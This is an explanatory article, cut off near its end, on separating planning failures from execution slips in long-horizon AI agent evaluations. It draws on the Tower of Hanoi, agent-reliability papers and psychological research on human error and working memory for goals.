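# How to tell planning failures from execution slips in long-horizon agent evaluations

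## What is the difference between a planning failure and an execution failure?

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly on an environment, through tools or moves, to reach a goal such as booking a flight, repairing software or solving a puzzle. Many of these tasks are long-horizon, meaning that they need many dependent steps even when done in the best way. Evaluators usually score such a task at the end, by whether the agent reached the goal, so a score of zero can result from either a planning failure or an execution failure. A planning failure occurs when the agent chooses a course that could never have reached the goal, and an execution failure occurs when it chooses a good course but goes wrong while following it. Psychologists who study human error draw much the same distinction between mistakes, which are errors in planning, and slips and lapses, which are errors in execution.

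### Plan, execution and knowledge

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies how long language models can keep carrying out simple instructions. It defines planning as "deciding what steps to take, and in what sequence", and execution as carrying out those steps. A third term, knowledge, covers information about the types of step and how to combine them. The length of a task is the number of steps it takes to complete.

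In the paper's example, an agent has a page of flight search results and must choose a flight to suit a traveller. One plan would be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, then apply any discounts or reward programmes, then choose on cost and travel time. At each step, the agent retrieves information and combines it with what it has already worked out.

Suppose the traveller has two suitcases and the agent books a flight that allows only one. If the plan never included a baggage check, this is a planning failure, because the agent would have booked the wrong flight even if it had followed the plan perfectly. If the plan included the check but the agent recorded one flight's allowance under another, it is an execution failure. Missing knowledge can cause either kind of failure. An agent that does not know that the cheapest fares exclude checked bags may leave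 the check out of its plan, or it may make the check and misjudge the result. This is why Sinha and colleagues give the model both the plan and the knowledge when they want to measure execution alone.

A plan can be a written list of steps or a rule that generates the steps one after another. For long tasks, a rule is often the only practical form. In either case, a failure is a planning failure if the agent would have missed the goal even by carrying out the plan perfectly.

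### The Tower of Hanoi

Both psychologists and AI researchers have used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because its rule is short but the list of steps can be very long. The puzzle has three pegs and several disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must rebuild the whole tower on another peg. Each move transfers a single disk from the top of one stack to another peg, and no disk may ever rest on a smaller one.

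Call the starting peg A, the spare peg B and the goal peg C. To move a tower of N disks from A to C:

1. Move the top N − 1 disks from A to B.
2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the N − 1 disks from B to C.

The first and third instructions are Tower of Hanoi problems with one disk fewer and the pegs in different roles, so the solver applies the same procedure to them, down to a single disk. A procedure that calls itself is recursive. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so one disk takes one move, two take three, three take seven, and N disks take 2^N − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk cannot move to C until all the others are on B. The procedure stays three lines long, but nine disks need 511 moves and twenty need more than a million.

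### Two failed runs

The table sets the seven-move solution for three disks beside two runs that fail. Disk 1 is the smallest.

| Move | Correct solution | Wrong-peg run | Move-5 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disk 1, A to C | disk 1, A to B | disk 1, A to C |
| 2 | disk 2, A to B | disk 2, A to C | disk 2, A to B |
| 3 | disk 1, C to B | disk 1, B to C | disk 1, C to B |
| 4 | disk 3, A to C | disk 3, A to B | disk 3, A to C |
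| 5 | disk 1, B to A | disk 1, C to A | disk 1, B to C |
| 6 | disk 2, B to C | disk 2, C to B | disk 2, B to C (illegal) |
| 7 | disk 1, A to C | disk 1, A to B | run over |

In the wrong-peg run, the solver works from a faulty rule, which is to always put the smallest disk on the spare peg first. It follows this rule without error and all seven of its moves are legal, but the complete tower ends up on B instead of the target peg.

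In the move-5 run, the solver has the right solution and follows it for four moves. At move 5, it should move disk 1 to A but instead moves it to C, which is legal, and then continues with the remaining moves on its list. Move 6 would now put disk 2 on top of disk 1, which is illegal, so the evaluator stops the run. If the solver had noticed the error before move 6, it could have fixed it with one extra move, taking disk 1 from C to A.

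Both runs score zero. If anything, a marker who gave credit for legal moves would prefer the wrong-peg run, with seven out of seven.

The two failures need different fixes. The solver in the move-5 run already has a perfect plan, so it needs a way to keep its place, a check after each move, or a program to make the moves for it. None of these would fix the wrong-peg run, because all seven moves are legal and follow the solver's own rule, so a check for either would pass them. Retrying would probably be enough after the slip at move 5, but a solver with the faulty rule would build the same tower on B every time.

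In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues built this difference into a travel-booking system. A conventional planning program outlines a trip, and language-model agents make the individual bookings. If a booking fails, the system retries it. If an agent completes a booking that conflicts with the rest of the trip, retrying does not help, so the system draws up a new plan.

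Other researchers have tried remedies for either planning or execution failures. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents' planning in environments with no randomness. Agents that chose one step at a time still made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered from them. Agents that looked ahead and compared whole courses of action stayed on a correct path for much longer. The first move of the Tower of Hanoi is a small example of the same problem. Putting disk 1 on B looks as good as putting it on C until the solver works out where the largest disk has to go.

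*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared ways of running a plan that an agent had already declared. The baseline agent wrote a plan, then worked through it by alternating reasoning and action. Replacing this general-purpose loop with an executor built for the type of plan raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The baseline scores alone did not show that changing the executor would help much more on ALFWorld. The remaining software failures may not all come from bad plans, since the new executors may have faults of their own.

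Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns from a language model's context made later errors less likely. They also point to tools, which shift work from the model to reliable programs, though the model must still call the right tool at the right time. Telling models to check their own answers helped less than one might hope.

Checking looks valuable if it catches the first error. In the software-engineering runs analysed in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that gap may be because hard steps come in clusters. But the agents seldom found and undid their first mistake, and an uncorrected mistake can ruin the later steps that depend on it.

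### What a more reliable model could do

The cause of failure also matters for forecasting. Sinha and colleagues give a simple formula for how accuracy on single steps affects the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error. Its chance of completing *t* steps is then *p* to the power *t*. The horizon length, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s*, is about ln *s* / ln *p*. For a success rate of one half, 99% accuracy per step gives a horizon of 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and accuracy per step was not constant in their own experiments.

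A nine-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 511 moves. A solver that follows the right procedure with 99% accuracy per move would finish fewer than one attempt in a hundred. At 99.9% accuracy it would finish about 60% of attempts, and at 99.99% about 95%. Someone who saw only the first result might well conclude that the solver didn't know the procedure, and then be surprised when a slightly more accurate model finished most of its attempts.

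A solver with the wrong-peg rule would finish none at any of these accuracies. Greater reliability would only deliver the tower to B more often. (The faulty rule happens to be correct for an even number of disks, so an evaluator who tested towers of four, six and eight would never discover it.)

Real success rates seldom come with the information that such a forecast needs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. A perfectly reliable executor with the same plans would raise the October figure to 100% if all the other tasks failed in execution, but leave it at 46% if they all failed in planning. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and the published figures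 do not narrow it down. The report's headings cover agent usage, research activity and outputs such as lines of code, but not the causes of failure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which both cover the report, do not mention any causes either.

There are only weak hints. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Writing that code may require better plans, or it may just involve more chances for execution errors. According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment. That sounds like a complaint about planning, but nobody counted how many failures it explained. The rise since March is also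 hard to interpret, because OpenAI changed its method and its researchers may have changed what they delegate.

OpenAI's previous report, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), gives more detail on method. An AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a new plan from the researcher or a reminder about a forgotten file, and both count the same.

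### Coarse plans and fine plans

Even in the Tower of Hanoi, the line between planning and execution is less sharp than it has looked so far. It has looked sharp because the puzzle has an obvious smallest step.

The seven moves in the wrong-peg run could also come from a solver with the correct recursive plan, which is to move the top two disks to B, the largest to C, and then the two disks onto the largest. This solver makes its mistake in working out the first step. To get the two-disk tower onto B, it must first move disk 1 to C. It moves disk 1 to B instead, and after three moves the pair is on C. The largest disk can then move only to B, and the whole tower ends up there as before.

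The three-part plan was right, but the solver did not carry out its first part, so at that level this is an execution failure. It is also a planning failure at the level of single moves, because the solver's list of moves would have failed no matter who carried it out. Both descriptions are correct because plans can be coarse or detailed, and working out the details of a coarse plan counts both as executing that plan and as making a more detailed one.

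Agents often have to make a plan of their own to execute a step of a larger one. In the travel system that Daneshi and colleagues describe, "book a flight" is a single step of the plan. The agent that receives the step must search the listings, compare them and decide which tools to call in which order, so it is executing the trip plan and planning the booking. Similarly, when OpenAI's researchers delegate a three-hour task, they have already decided that the task is worth doing and roughly what it involves. If the agent then designs a hopeless experiment, it fails to execute their plan because its own plan is bad.

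The same runs can therefore produce different statistics depending on which level of plan the evaluator chooses. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) includes in its "planning error" category cases where the agent has an appropriate high-level plan but takes a wrong single action. Under the definitions used here, those are execution failures if "plan" means the high-level plan, so an evaluator using the paper's scheme would report more planning errors than one using ours.

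Sinha and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty of separating planning from execution by making the steps tiny. Each step in their experiment consists of looking up a number and adding it to a running total, which leaves very little to plan within the step. They acknowledge that realistic tasks are messier. Several plans may be correct, so an agent can depart from the one it received without making an error. A plan may also seem correct only because it is too vague to be wrong. For tasks like these, the evaluator has to say in advance how detailed the plan is and which departures from it count as errors.

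## How do psychologists classify human error?

Psychologists usually identify the relevant plan by asking what the person meant to do. People can often report this, at least shortly afterwards, and most of the classifications below depend on such reports.

### How slips happen

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 errors, some 200 of them from his own collection, and proposed a mechanism that would produce them. Its basic unit is the schema, an organised piece of memory that can direct a skilled action such as braking or turning into a street. An intention is the highest-level schema. It activates lower-level schemas for the parts of the action, and each runs when the situation matches its trigger conditions. A driver who intends to go home can therefore brake and turn largely automatically while talking to a passenger. If a schema is strongly activated,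 even a fairly poor match can trigger it.

Slips can arise at each point in this process. A person forming an intention may misread the situation or specify the action too loosely. In one of the slips Norman collected, someone meant to throw a dirty T-shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet, which was in a different room. The two containers have similar shapes, so a vague description of the target fits both.

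Activation goes wrong when the wrong schema becomes active or the right one fades. Norman's example is a trip to the fish store along a route almost the same as his route home. He needs a special schema for the one turn that differs. If it is not active enough when he reaches the turn, he follows the stronger habit and arrives home without any fish. Norman calls this a capture error. In another of his cases, the right schema fades and a person stares into the refrigerator with no idea why. Norman counts that as a slip too, although most later writers would call it a lapse because memory failed.

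In the third group, the right schemas are active but one of them is triggered at the wrong moment. For example, a runner who was counting steps decided to say good morning to a woman ahead. She said it first, and the runner replied "Thirty-three".

Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, estimates that capture by habit accounts for about 40% of absent-minded slips. These slips are occasionally fatal. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died when a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck.

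### Reason's three questions

Norman left bad decisions and faulty problem-solving out of his scheme. Reason covers them as well, by asking three questions in order:

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the error is a slip or a lapse.
3. Did the actions achieve the desired outcome? If not, the error is probably a mistake, meaning that the plan was inadequate.

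The "probably" is there because a good plan can also fail through bad luck. In the Tower of Hanoi examples, the move-5 run gets a "no" at the second question and the wrong-peg run gets one at the third. Because of the order of the questions, the test misses a bad plan that is also carried out badly, since it stops at the "no" to the second question.

Reason also divides an action into four stages. A person formulates a plan, stores the intention until the right time, executes it, and monitors progress with occasional checks. Mistakes occur in the first stage, lapses mainly in the second, and slips in the third. When monitoring fails, any of these errors can go undetected.

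In an earlier book chapter, *Performance levels and error types* (1990), Reason concluded that dividing errors into slips and mistakes was too coarse. He adopted three levels of performance from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level people carry out practised routines, at the rule-based level they apply a stored solution to a familiar kind of problem, and at the knowledge-based level they have to work out something new. Slips and lapses happen at the skill-based level, while mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based.

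| Type | What goes wrong | Reason's medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based slip | A practised action departs from the intention | A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 |
| Skill-based lapse | Memory fails | A nurse gives a dose late |
| Rule-based mistake | The person applies a bad rule, or a good one in the wrong case | A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems |
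| Knowledge-based mistake | The person lacks the knowledge to form a good plan | A junior doctor does not adjust the dose, not knowing that kidney patients need it |

Applying a good rule in the wrong case is one kind of rule-based mistake. Reason's example is a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the signs of meningitis. Similarly, the wrong-peg rule works for towers with an even number of disks, so a solver who learned it on four disks and applied it to three would be making a rule-based mistake. If the solver had no rule and guessed the first move, the mistake would be knowledge-based.

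Violations need a separate category. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) follows Reason in defining them as deliberate departures from safe operating procedures. A violation is not always a failure, since a driver who speeds may simply arrive early. Observers also cannot always recognise a violation. A mechanic who skips an item on a checklist may have forgotten it (a lapse), wrongly believed that it did not apply to this engine (a mistake), or known that it applied but skipped it to go home sooner (a violation).

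### How often people err, and how often they notice

Some percentages for these types are in common use. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), a page on an aviation-safety reference site, classes 61% of errors as skill-based, 27% as rule-based and 11% as knowledge-based. It also reports that people detect an average of 86%, 73% and 70% of these errors themselves, respectively. The page cites no study for any of these figures and lists Reason's 1990 book only as further reading. The figures are best avoided, because results from the studies that can be identified vary greatly with the task and with how the researchers collected the errors.

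In Carl Martin Allwood's classic 1984 experiment, sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. Of their errors, 62% were execution errors, such as miscalculations, 21% were errors in choosing a solution method, 9% were skipped steps and 5% were errors in higher-level mathematics. Alexander reports that people noticed 87% of their execution errors and 52% of their method errors. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, gives 83% and 48% for the same experiment, so at least one summary is slightly wrong. In both summaries, though, people noticed a larger share of their execution errors than of their method errors. Panko adds that they noticed a quarter of the higher-level mathematical errors and none of the skipped steps.

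In an earlier experiment, reported in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), people noticed only 25 of their 56 errors. The most common clue was a calculation that gave an extreme value. This clue helps people notice miscalculations more than wrong methods, because a wrong method applied correctly can easily produce an ordinary-looking number.

A 1987 experiment by Antonio Rizzo and others, which Alexander also summarises, found a more complicated pattern. Sixteen people searching a database made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them. That 86% covers all types of error, and it may be a coincidence that SKYbrary gives the same figure for skill-based errors alone. When the complexity of the task varied, people missed similar shares of each type: 16% of slips and lapses, 14% of rule-based mistakes and 18% of knowledge-based mistakes. When they looked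 up different items in the same record, they missed 32% of knowledge-based mistakes but only 5% of slips and lapses and 6% of rule-based mistakes. In both conditions, people missed rule-based mistakes about as often as slips and lapses.

The types differed more consistently in how people noticed them. People noticed most slips and lapses suddenly. With knowledge-based mistakes, they more often began by suspecting that a result looked strange. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, explain the difference by the role of intention. A slip conflicts with what the person meant to do, so the person can catch it by comparing the action with the intention, sometimes before the action is complete. When someone makes a mistake, the action matches the intention, so only the outcome can reveal the error. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*,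 add that the person may not have had the relevant expectation beforehand. A surprising result can bring to mind the knowledge that shows it to be wrong.

Outside the laboratory, error figures depend heavily on who records the errors. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes from diaries. According to Alexander's account of Sellen's diary work, 75 people took part and only 15.6% of the errors needed someone else to point them out. In a 1962 hospital study, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them and so would have left them all out of a diary.

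Alexander's own data are selective in another way, because they come from incident reports filed by airline crews. Of 1,091 reports that fitted the profile, 245 gave enough detail to use. Lapses made up 41% of the errors, mistakes 39% and slips 20%. Where the detector was known, crew members caught their own errors in 24% of cases and air traffic control caught 53%. Alexander found no significant difference between slips, lapses and mistakes in who detected them. However, a pilot who corrects a slip at once has nothing to report, so most slips in the database are ones that weren't corrected immediately. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the idea that people catch their own slips.

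Blavier and colleagues judge omissions to be the hardest errors to notice, which fits the skipped steps in Allwood's experiment. They also cite one study in which observers spotted other people's mistakes more easily than their slips, the reverse of the usual pattern. A plausible explanation is that an observer who knows the subject can recognise a bad plan but may take a slip for a deliberate choice.

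### One act, several possible causes

Diagnosing a failure with these categories requires knowing what the person intended, which is hard to infer from the failure itself. For example, in 88 of Alexander's incidents, an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Slips caused 17 of these deviations, lapses caused 42 and mistakes caused 29.

In one incident, air traffic control cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet and the captain set the altitude window to 3,000. Alexander calls this a slip, because the captain had understood the clearance and meant to enter 8,000. If the captain had instead misheard the clearance as 3,000, the setting and the descent would have been the same, but the intention would have been wrong and the error would be a mistake. An analyst can tell the two cases apart only from the report of what the captain meant. Crews write these reports afterward and can gain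 immunity from penalties by filing them. Alexander accepts that they are rarely accurate in every detail.

Omissions are particularly hard to diagnose because, according to Reason, they can arise at any of his four stages. The person may never have planned the action, may have forgotten the intention, may have left the action out while carrying out the rest, or may have failed to notice that it was missing. The junior doctor in his example left out a dose adjustment through ignorance, but an experienced doctor could leave out the same adjustment after an interruption and write an identical prescription. Alexander's scheme treats omissions as equivalent to lapses, which would misclassify the junior doctor's error.

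Some errors are hard to classify even when the intention is fully known. Norman describes people who type text into an editor while it is waiting for commands. He counts this as a slip in forming the intention, because the person has misread the state of the machine, but he also says that the person carries out the action properly. Under Reason's questions, the error should be a mistake, because the actions went as planned but did not achieve the goal. The Welsh bus driver's accident is hard to classify for the same reason. Reason treats it as a habit intrusion, but the driver presumably meant to take that road and forgot the height of the bus.

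Norman accepts that most slips have several causes and that many fit more than one of his categories. For example, one person answered a ringing office phone by bellowing "Come in". This could be a misreading of the situation, a loosely specified action, or capture by the habit of answering a knock at the door.

### Do independent coders agree?

A diagnosis of error type is unreliable if two people who read the same record often disagree about it. Panko and Richard Halverson tested their agreement by sorting 209 spreadsheet errors into mechanical errors (such as typing a wrong number), logic errors (such as choosing a wrong formula) and omissions. They disagreed about only one error, which occurred in three of the spreadsheets. Panko reports this as 99.6% agreement, but counting the three instances separately would make it 98.6%.

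This agreement is impressive, but the two coders had invented the scheme, and their categories are not quite Reason's. Their one disagreement was over whether the plan or its execution was at fault. Three people had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One coder thought they had the logic wrong, and the other thought they had made a mechanical error. After a discussion, the coders settled on a mechanical error.

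Alexander and a second researcher analysed each aviation report independently and discussed their differences until they agreed. The thesis gives no figure for how often they differed, but readers can roughly check the labels for consistency because the researchers classified every incident under two schemes. In Reason's system, slips and lapses are always skill-based and mistakes never are, so the totals should match, but the researchers counted 150 slips and lapses and 185 skill-based errors. At least 35 of the 244 classified incidents, about one in seven, must therefore have a pair of labels that contradict each other under Reason's system.

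Alexander also cites a 1997 study in which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell could place 91.3% of the errors in a military accident database within Reason's categories. That figure measures coverage, and two coders could each find a category for every error yet disagree about most of them. None of this work shows how often coders new to a scheme, working independently, agree on whether an error was a slip or a mistake.

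### Classifying errors without the intention

One way around the problem is to compare behaviour with the task instead of with the person's intention. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) starts from a formal model of how people should do a task. The model breaks a goal into activities and the activities into single actions. It specifies what must be true before each activity can start, repeat or finish, and which actions must follow a fixed order. It can also allow actions in any order, or a choice of exactly one from several, so not every variation has to count as an error.

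An analyst then classifies an error by which part of the model the behaviour departs from and which information the person failed to attend to. The approach builds on Erik Hollnagel's list of observable error forms, such as omitting an action, repeating one, jumping ahead or inserting something unplanned. These combine into more complex forms, such as reversing two steps. Bolton considers the distinctions between Reason's types of slip "fuzzy" and wants definitions with a precise mathematical meaning. With such definitions, two analysts using the same model and record should find the same departures.

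Bolton assumes that the operator has learned the task and knows how to do it properly, which makes slips the relevant kind of error. That is reasonable for a trained pilot or nurse, but not when the question is whether the person knew the task. Blavier and colleagues give the example of a person who absent-mindedly puts milk in a coffee machine instead of water. A model of coffee-making would flag the milk at the same step whether the person was distracted or believed that coffee machines run on milk. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model of the correct solution would locate the first departure at move 1 in the wrong-peg run and at move 5 in the other. Both locations are correct and useful, but under Bolton's assumption both errors would be classified as slips.

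### What a finished spreadsheet hides

Most research on spreadsheet errors starts from finished spreadsheets, so it is a good test of how much people can learn from an end product. Panko describes a collection in which 82 people each built a forecast income statement for a decision-maker. The original classification put 41% of the errors in the mechanical category, which Panko later divided into slips (19% of all errors) and lapses (22%). Many of the lapses happened while people were reading two years of unit costs for labour and materials, which seems to have overloaded their memory. A wrong number in a cell could be a slip, where someone mistyped the right cost, or a lapse, where someone misremembered the cost and typed it accurately. A check on typing would not prevent the lapse, because that person needs to keep the list of costs in view.

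The finished product also omits every error that its maker corrected, which distorts the proportions. In Allwood's experiment, as Panko reports it, execution errors made up about 60% of all errors but only 29% of those that remained at the end. The share of skipped steps rose from 9% to 29%, because nobody noticed any of them, and the share of errors in method and higher-level mathematics rose from about a quarter to 40%. A marker who saw only the final answers would conclude that these people had trouble mainly with method and missing steps, when most of their errors were in execution.

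Panko doubts that anyone could tell from a completed spreadsheet whether an error was rule-based or knowledge-based, and advises error-checkers to examine the requirements, designs and algorithms too. Watching people work can also help. When Panko and Halverson observed students building spreadsheets in teams, students sometimes warned their teammates about an error, but the teammates ignored them. Panko and Halverson called these Cassandra errors, after the prophet whom nobody believed, and contrasted them with Eureka errors, which are obvious once someone points them out. Working in groups helped greatly with Eureka errors but very little with Cassandra errors.

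A typing slip would normally be a Eureka error, since the person who made it has no reason to defend it, whereas someone who believes in a wrong formula does and may be able to argue for it. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, James Reason similarly says that the ideal plan is not always clear, so people may disagree about whether something was a mistake even after someone has detected it.

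## What do Tower of Hanoi experiments show about memory load?

Every position along the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi has one best next move, and researchers can teach people a procedure that always finds it. If people who know the procedure still make mistakes, something must have made it hard to carry out. The usual explanation is working memory, the limited capacity to hold and use information while doing a task.

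### Errors with a taught strategy

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, taught 45 students the recursive procedure and had them practise it on two and three disks. The students then solved larger and larger puzzles. The analysis covers three to seven disks because several students could not finish the eight-disk puzzle. Between puzzles, the researchers reminded the students to use the procedure, and at the end they questioned them to check that they had.

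A computer displayed the puzzle and blocked illegal moves. If a student made a legal move that departed from the procedure, the computer sounded a tone and the student had to undo the move before going on. Students therefore chose every move from a position on the shortest path, so each move was a separate test and, unlike in the move-5 run, an early error could not ruin the rest of the attempt.

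The researchers expected errors to depend on how many new subgoals a move required. A subgoal is a goal that the solver must reach before a larger one, such as getting disk 3 out of the way of disk 4. When a move required no new subgoals, error rates were low and similar for all the students compared. Error rates were higher when a move required one new subgoal, and higher still when it required two or more.

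The increase was steeper for students with lower scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people work out the rules behind a grid of figures and choose the missing one. Across all 45 students, errors on the Raven test and the Tower of Hanoi correlated at .77, which is close to the correlation between two sittings of the Raven test. Among the 34 students who scored 20 or more on the Raven test, the correlation was .57. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that both tasks depend on generating goals and keeping track of them in working memory.

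The researchers had given the students a strategy, so these errors did not come from lacking one. Some might still have come from students who only partly understood it, since they would do worst on moves that require applying it several times.

### Counting the subgoals

The memory load of each move follows from the procedure. To start moving a tower of N disks, the solver decides where the largest disk must go, then where the next largest must go to get out of its way, and so on down to the smallest. The solver can act on the last of these N destinations at once but has to remember the others, so the first move requires N − 1 new subgoals.

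Even-numbered moves in the Tower of Hanoi require no new planning. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered move to free a larger disk whose destination the solver has already worked out, and the next move takes the larger disk there.

For a later odd-numbered move, *m*, the load depends on which disk has just moved. Disk 2 moves on moves 2, 6, 10, ...; disk 3 on moves 4, 12, 20, ...; and disk 4 on moves 8, 24, 40, .... In general, the disk that has just moved is disk *v* + 1, where *v* is the number of times that 2 divides *m* − 1. The *v* smaller disks must now move onto it as a tower. Starting that tower requires *v* − 1 new subgoals, so the load at move *m* is *v* − 1.

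With four disks, move 1 requires three new subgoals. Move 9 requires two, because *m* − 1 is 8, which 2 divides three times. Moves 5 and 13 require one each, because 2 divides 4 and 12 twice each. The other moves require none.

The table compares this count with the time people took over each odd-numbered move. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) reprints these times from an experiment in which John Anderson and colleagues guided people towards the recursive procedure. The times cover only attempts that reached the goal in the minimum 15 moves.

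| Move | Disks in the tower that must move next | New subgoals | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

Even-numbered moves took between 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. The times mostly follow the number of new subgoals each move requires, but move 13 took much longer than move 5 although both require one. Altmann and Trafton propose that at move 13 people plan afresh from the largest disk still out of place, but at move 5 they can partly rely on a goal they set at the start.

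Adding a disk doubles the length of the puzzle but adds only one subgoal to its heaviest memory load. Carpenter and colleagues' five puzzles have 243 moves in total, of which 181 require no new subgoals, 31 require one and 31 require two or more. An average error rate per move would therefore mostly reflect the easy moves. It would also imply that accuracy is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues assume this in their simple formula for horizon length, but it plainly isn't true of people solving this puzzle.

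The hard moves differ from the easy ones in more than memory load. On an even-numbered move, the solver can either move the smallest disk again, which is pointless, or make the one other legal move. Someone who never moves the same disk twice in a row will therefore get every even-numbered move right without remembering any goals. On moves 3, 7, 11 and 15, the solver only has to put disk 1 on top of disk 2. Altmann and Trafton note that people pick up both shortcuts quickly and without instruction. Neither shortcut works on moves 1, 5, 9 and 13, so some of the gap between easy and hard moves may come from the shortcuts and not from memory. The shortcuts do not explain why two subgoals are worse than one, but the number of inferences might, because a solver who has to work out more destinations has more chances to get one wrong, even with a perfect memory.

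### When nobody teaches the strategy

In 1995, Marilyn Welsh and three colleagues gave 37 adults a 15-move puzzle and found that most errors occurred at moves 1, 5 and 9. The best solvers lengthened their pauses before these moves significantly more than poor solvers did, particularly at move 9. Most people said they used their pauses to plan, but poor solvers were as likely to say so as good ones. The researchers suggested that the errors might reflect unhelpful rules of thumb.

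That is a planning explanation, and it is hard to dismiss when solvers have to find their own strategy. In *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task*, Welsh and Huizinga (2005) analysed the results of 81 students who attempted 60 four-disk problems without any teaching. They then asked each student how to solve a 15-move problem and counted how many of four elements of the recursive strategy the answer contained. Students who knew more of the strategy solved more problems. Errors at moves 1, 5 and 9 could therefore come from not knowing the strategy, losing track of subgoals, or both. Carpenter and colleagues' results are more useful here because all their students had learned the strategy.

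### How people lose a subgoal

To plan the first move of the four-disk puzzle, a person decides that disk 4 must go to C, disk 3 to B, disk 2 to C and disk 1 to B. Two moves later, the person has to remember that disk 3 goes to B. There are three main accounts of how people do this.

The oldest account treats memory for goals as a stack, in which only the top goal is accessible. Each new subgoal goes on top, and completing it uncovers the one below. This suits the Tower of Hanoi because the top goal is always the next one the solver needs. Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere found that the timing of people's moves matched the predictions of a theory that organises goals this way. But a stack never loses a goal, so a stack-based model solves every puzzle in the minimum number of moves, as Altmann and Trafton point out. People in Anderson's experiment took more, averaging 19.2 moves on puzzles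 that needed 15 and 53.5 on puzzles that needed 31.

In the second account, people forget goals over time. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, describe a 2001 study by Anderson and Douglass in which people slowed down whenever they had to retrieve a goal. The longer ago they had formed the goal, the slower they were and the more likely they were to have forgotten it. Anderson and Douglass modelled this as ordinary forgetting. In their model, each subgoal is linked to the larger goal it serves, so a solver can forget a goal but never retrieves the wrong one.

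Altmann and Trafton's account adds competition. A person acts on whichever goal is most active in memory, and old goals stay around as clutter. The activation of a goal is

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

where *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since it was formed. Suppose that a solver rehearses a goal ten times in one second, which is about the rate that the model assumes. Its activation is then ln(10 / √1), or about 2.3. If the solver leaves it alone until it is ten seconds old, its activation falls to ln(10 / √10), or about 1.2. A newer goal with the same amount of rehearsal will now win. In practice, people need the goal for disk 3 between five and ten seconds after forming it.

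Rehearsing a goal more would make it easier to recall, but only up to a point, because a heavily rehearsed goal stays active after it is finished and interferes with later ones. Altmann and Trafton think that a cue brings the old goal back. The solver was thinking about disk 3 when choosing its destination, so seeing disk 3 uncovered two moves later makes the destination easier to recall. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the solver sometimes recalls the wrong goal. For example, a solver might recall "disk 3 to C" from an earlier puzzle and start working towards that instead.

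Recalling the wrong goal is hard to diagnose because the solver may then make a series of sensible moves towards it, which would look just like a bad plan carried out well. A solver who forgets a goal may instead hesitate or start planning again.

Altmann and Trafton built a simulation of their account and fitted it to the move times. It explained 99% of the variation in times for four disks and 95% for five, but a stack-based model fitted the times equally well, so errors are a better test. Without further adjustment, the simulation predicted averages of 17.7 moves for the four-disk puzzles and 50.6 for the five-disk puzzles, both within 10% of the real figures. This comparison slightly overstates the fit, because any solution requires most of those moves. Counting only moves beyond the minimum, the simulation predicted 2.7 for four disks and 19.6 for five, while people made 4.2 and 22.5.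 It did correctly predict that the fifth disk would make errors much more common.

### Interruptions

An interruption makes a person hold a goal for longer without acting on it. Hodgetts and Jones used the Tower of London, a related puzzle in which the solver rearranges disks of equal size to match a picture. Each test problem took six moves. After the third move, the puzzle sometimes disappeared and the solver had to fill in a short mood checklist.

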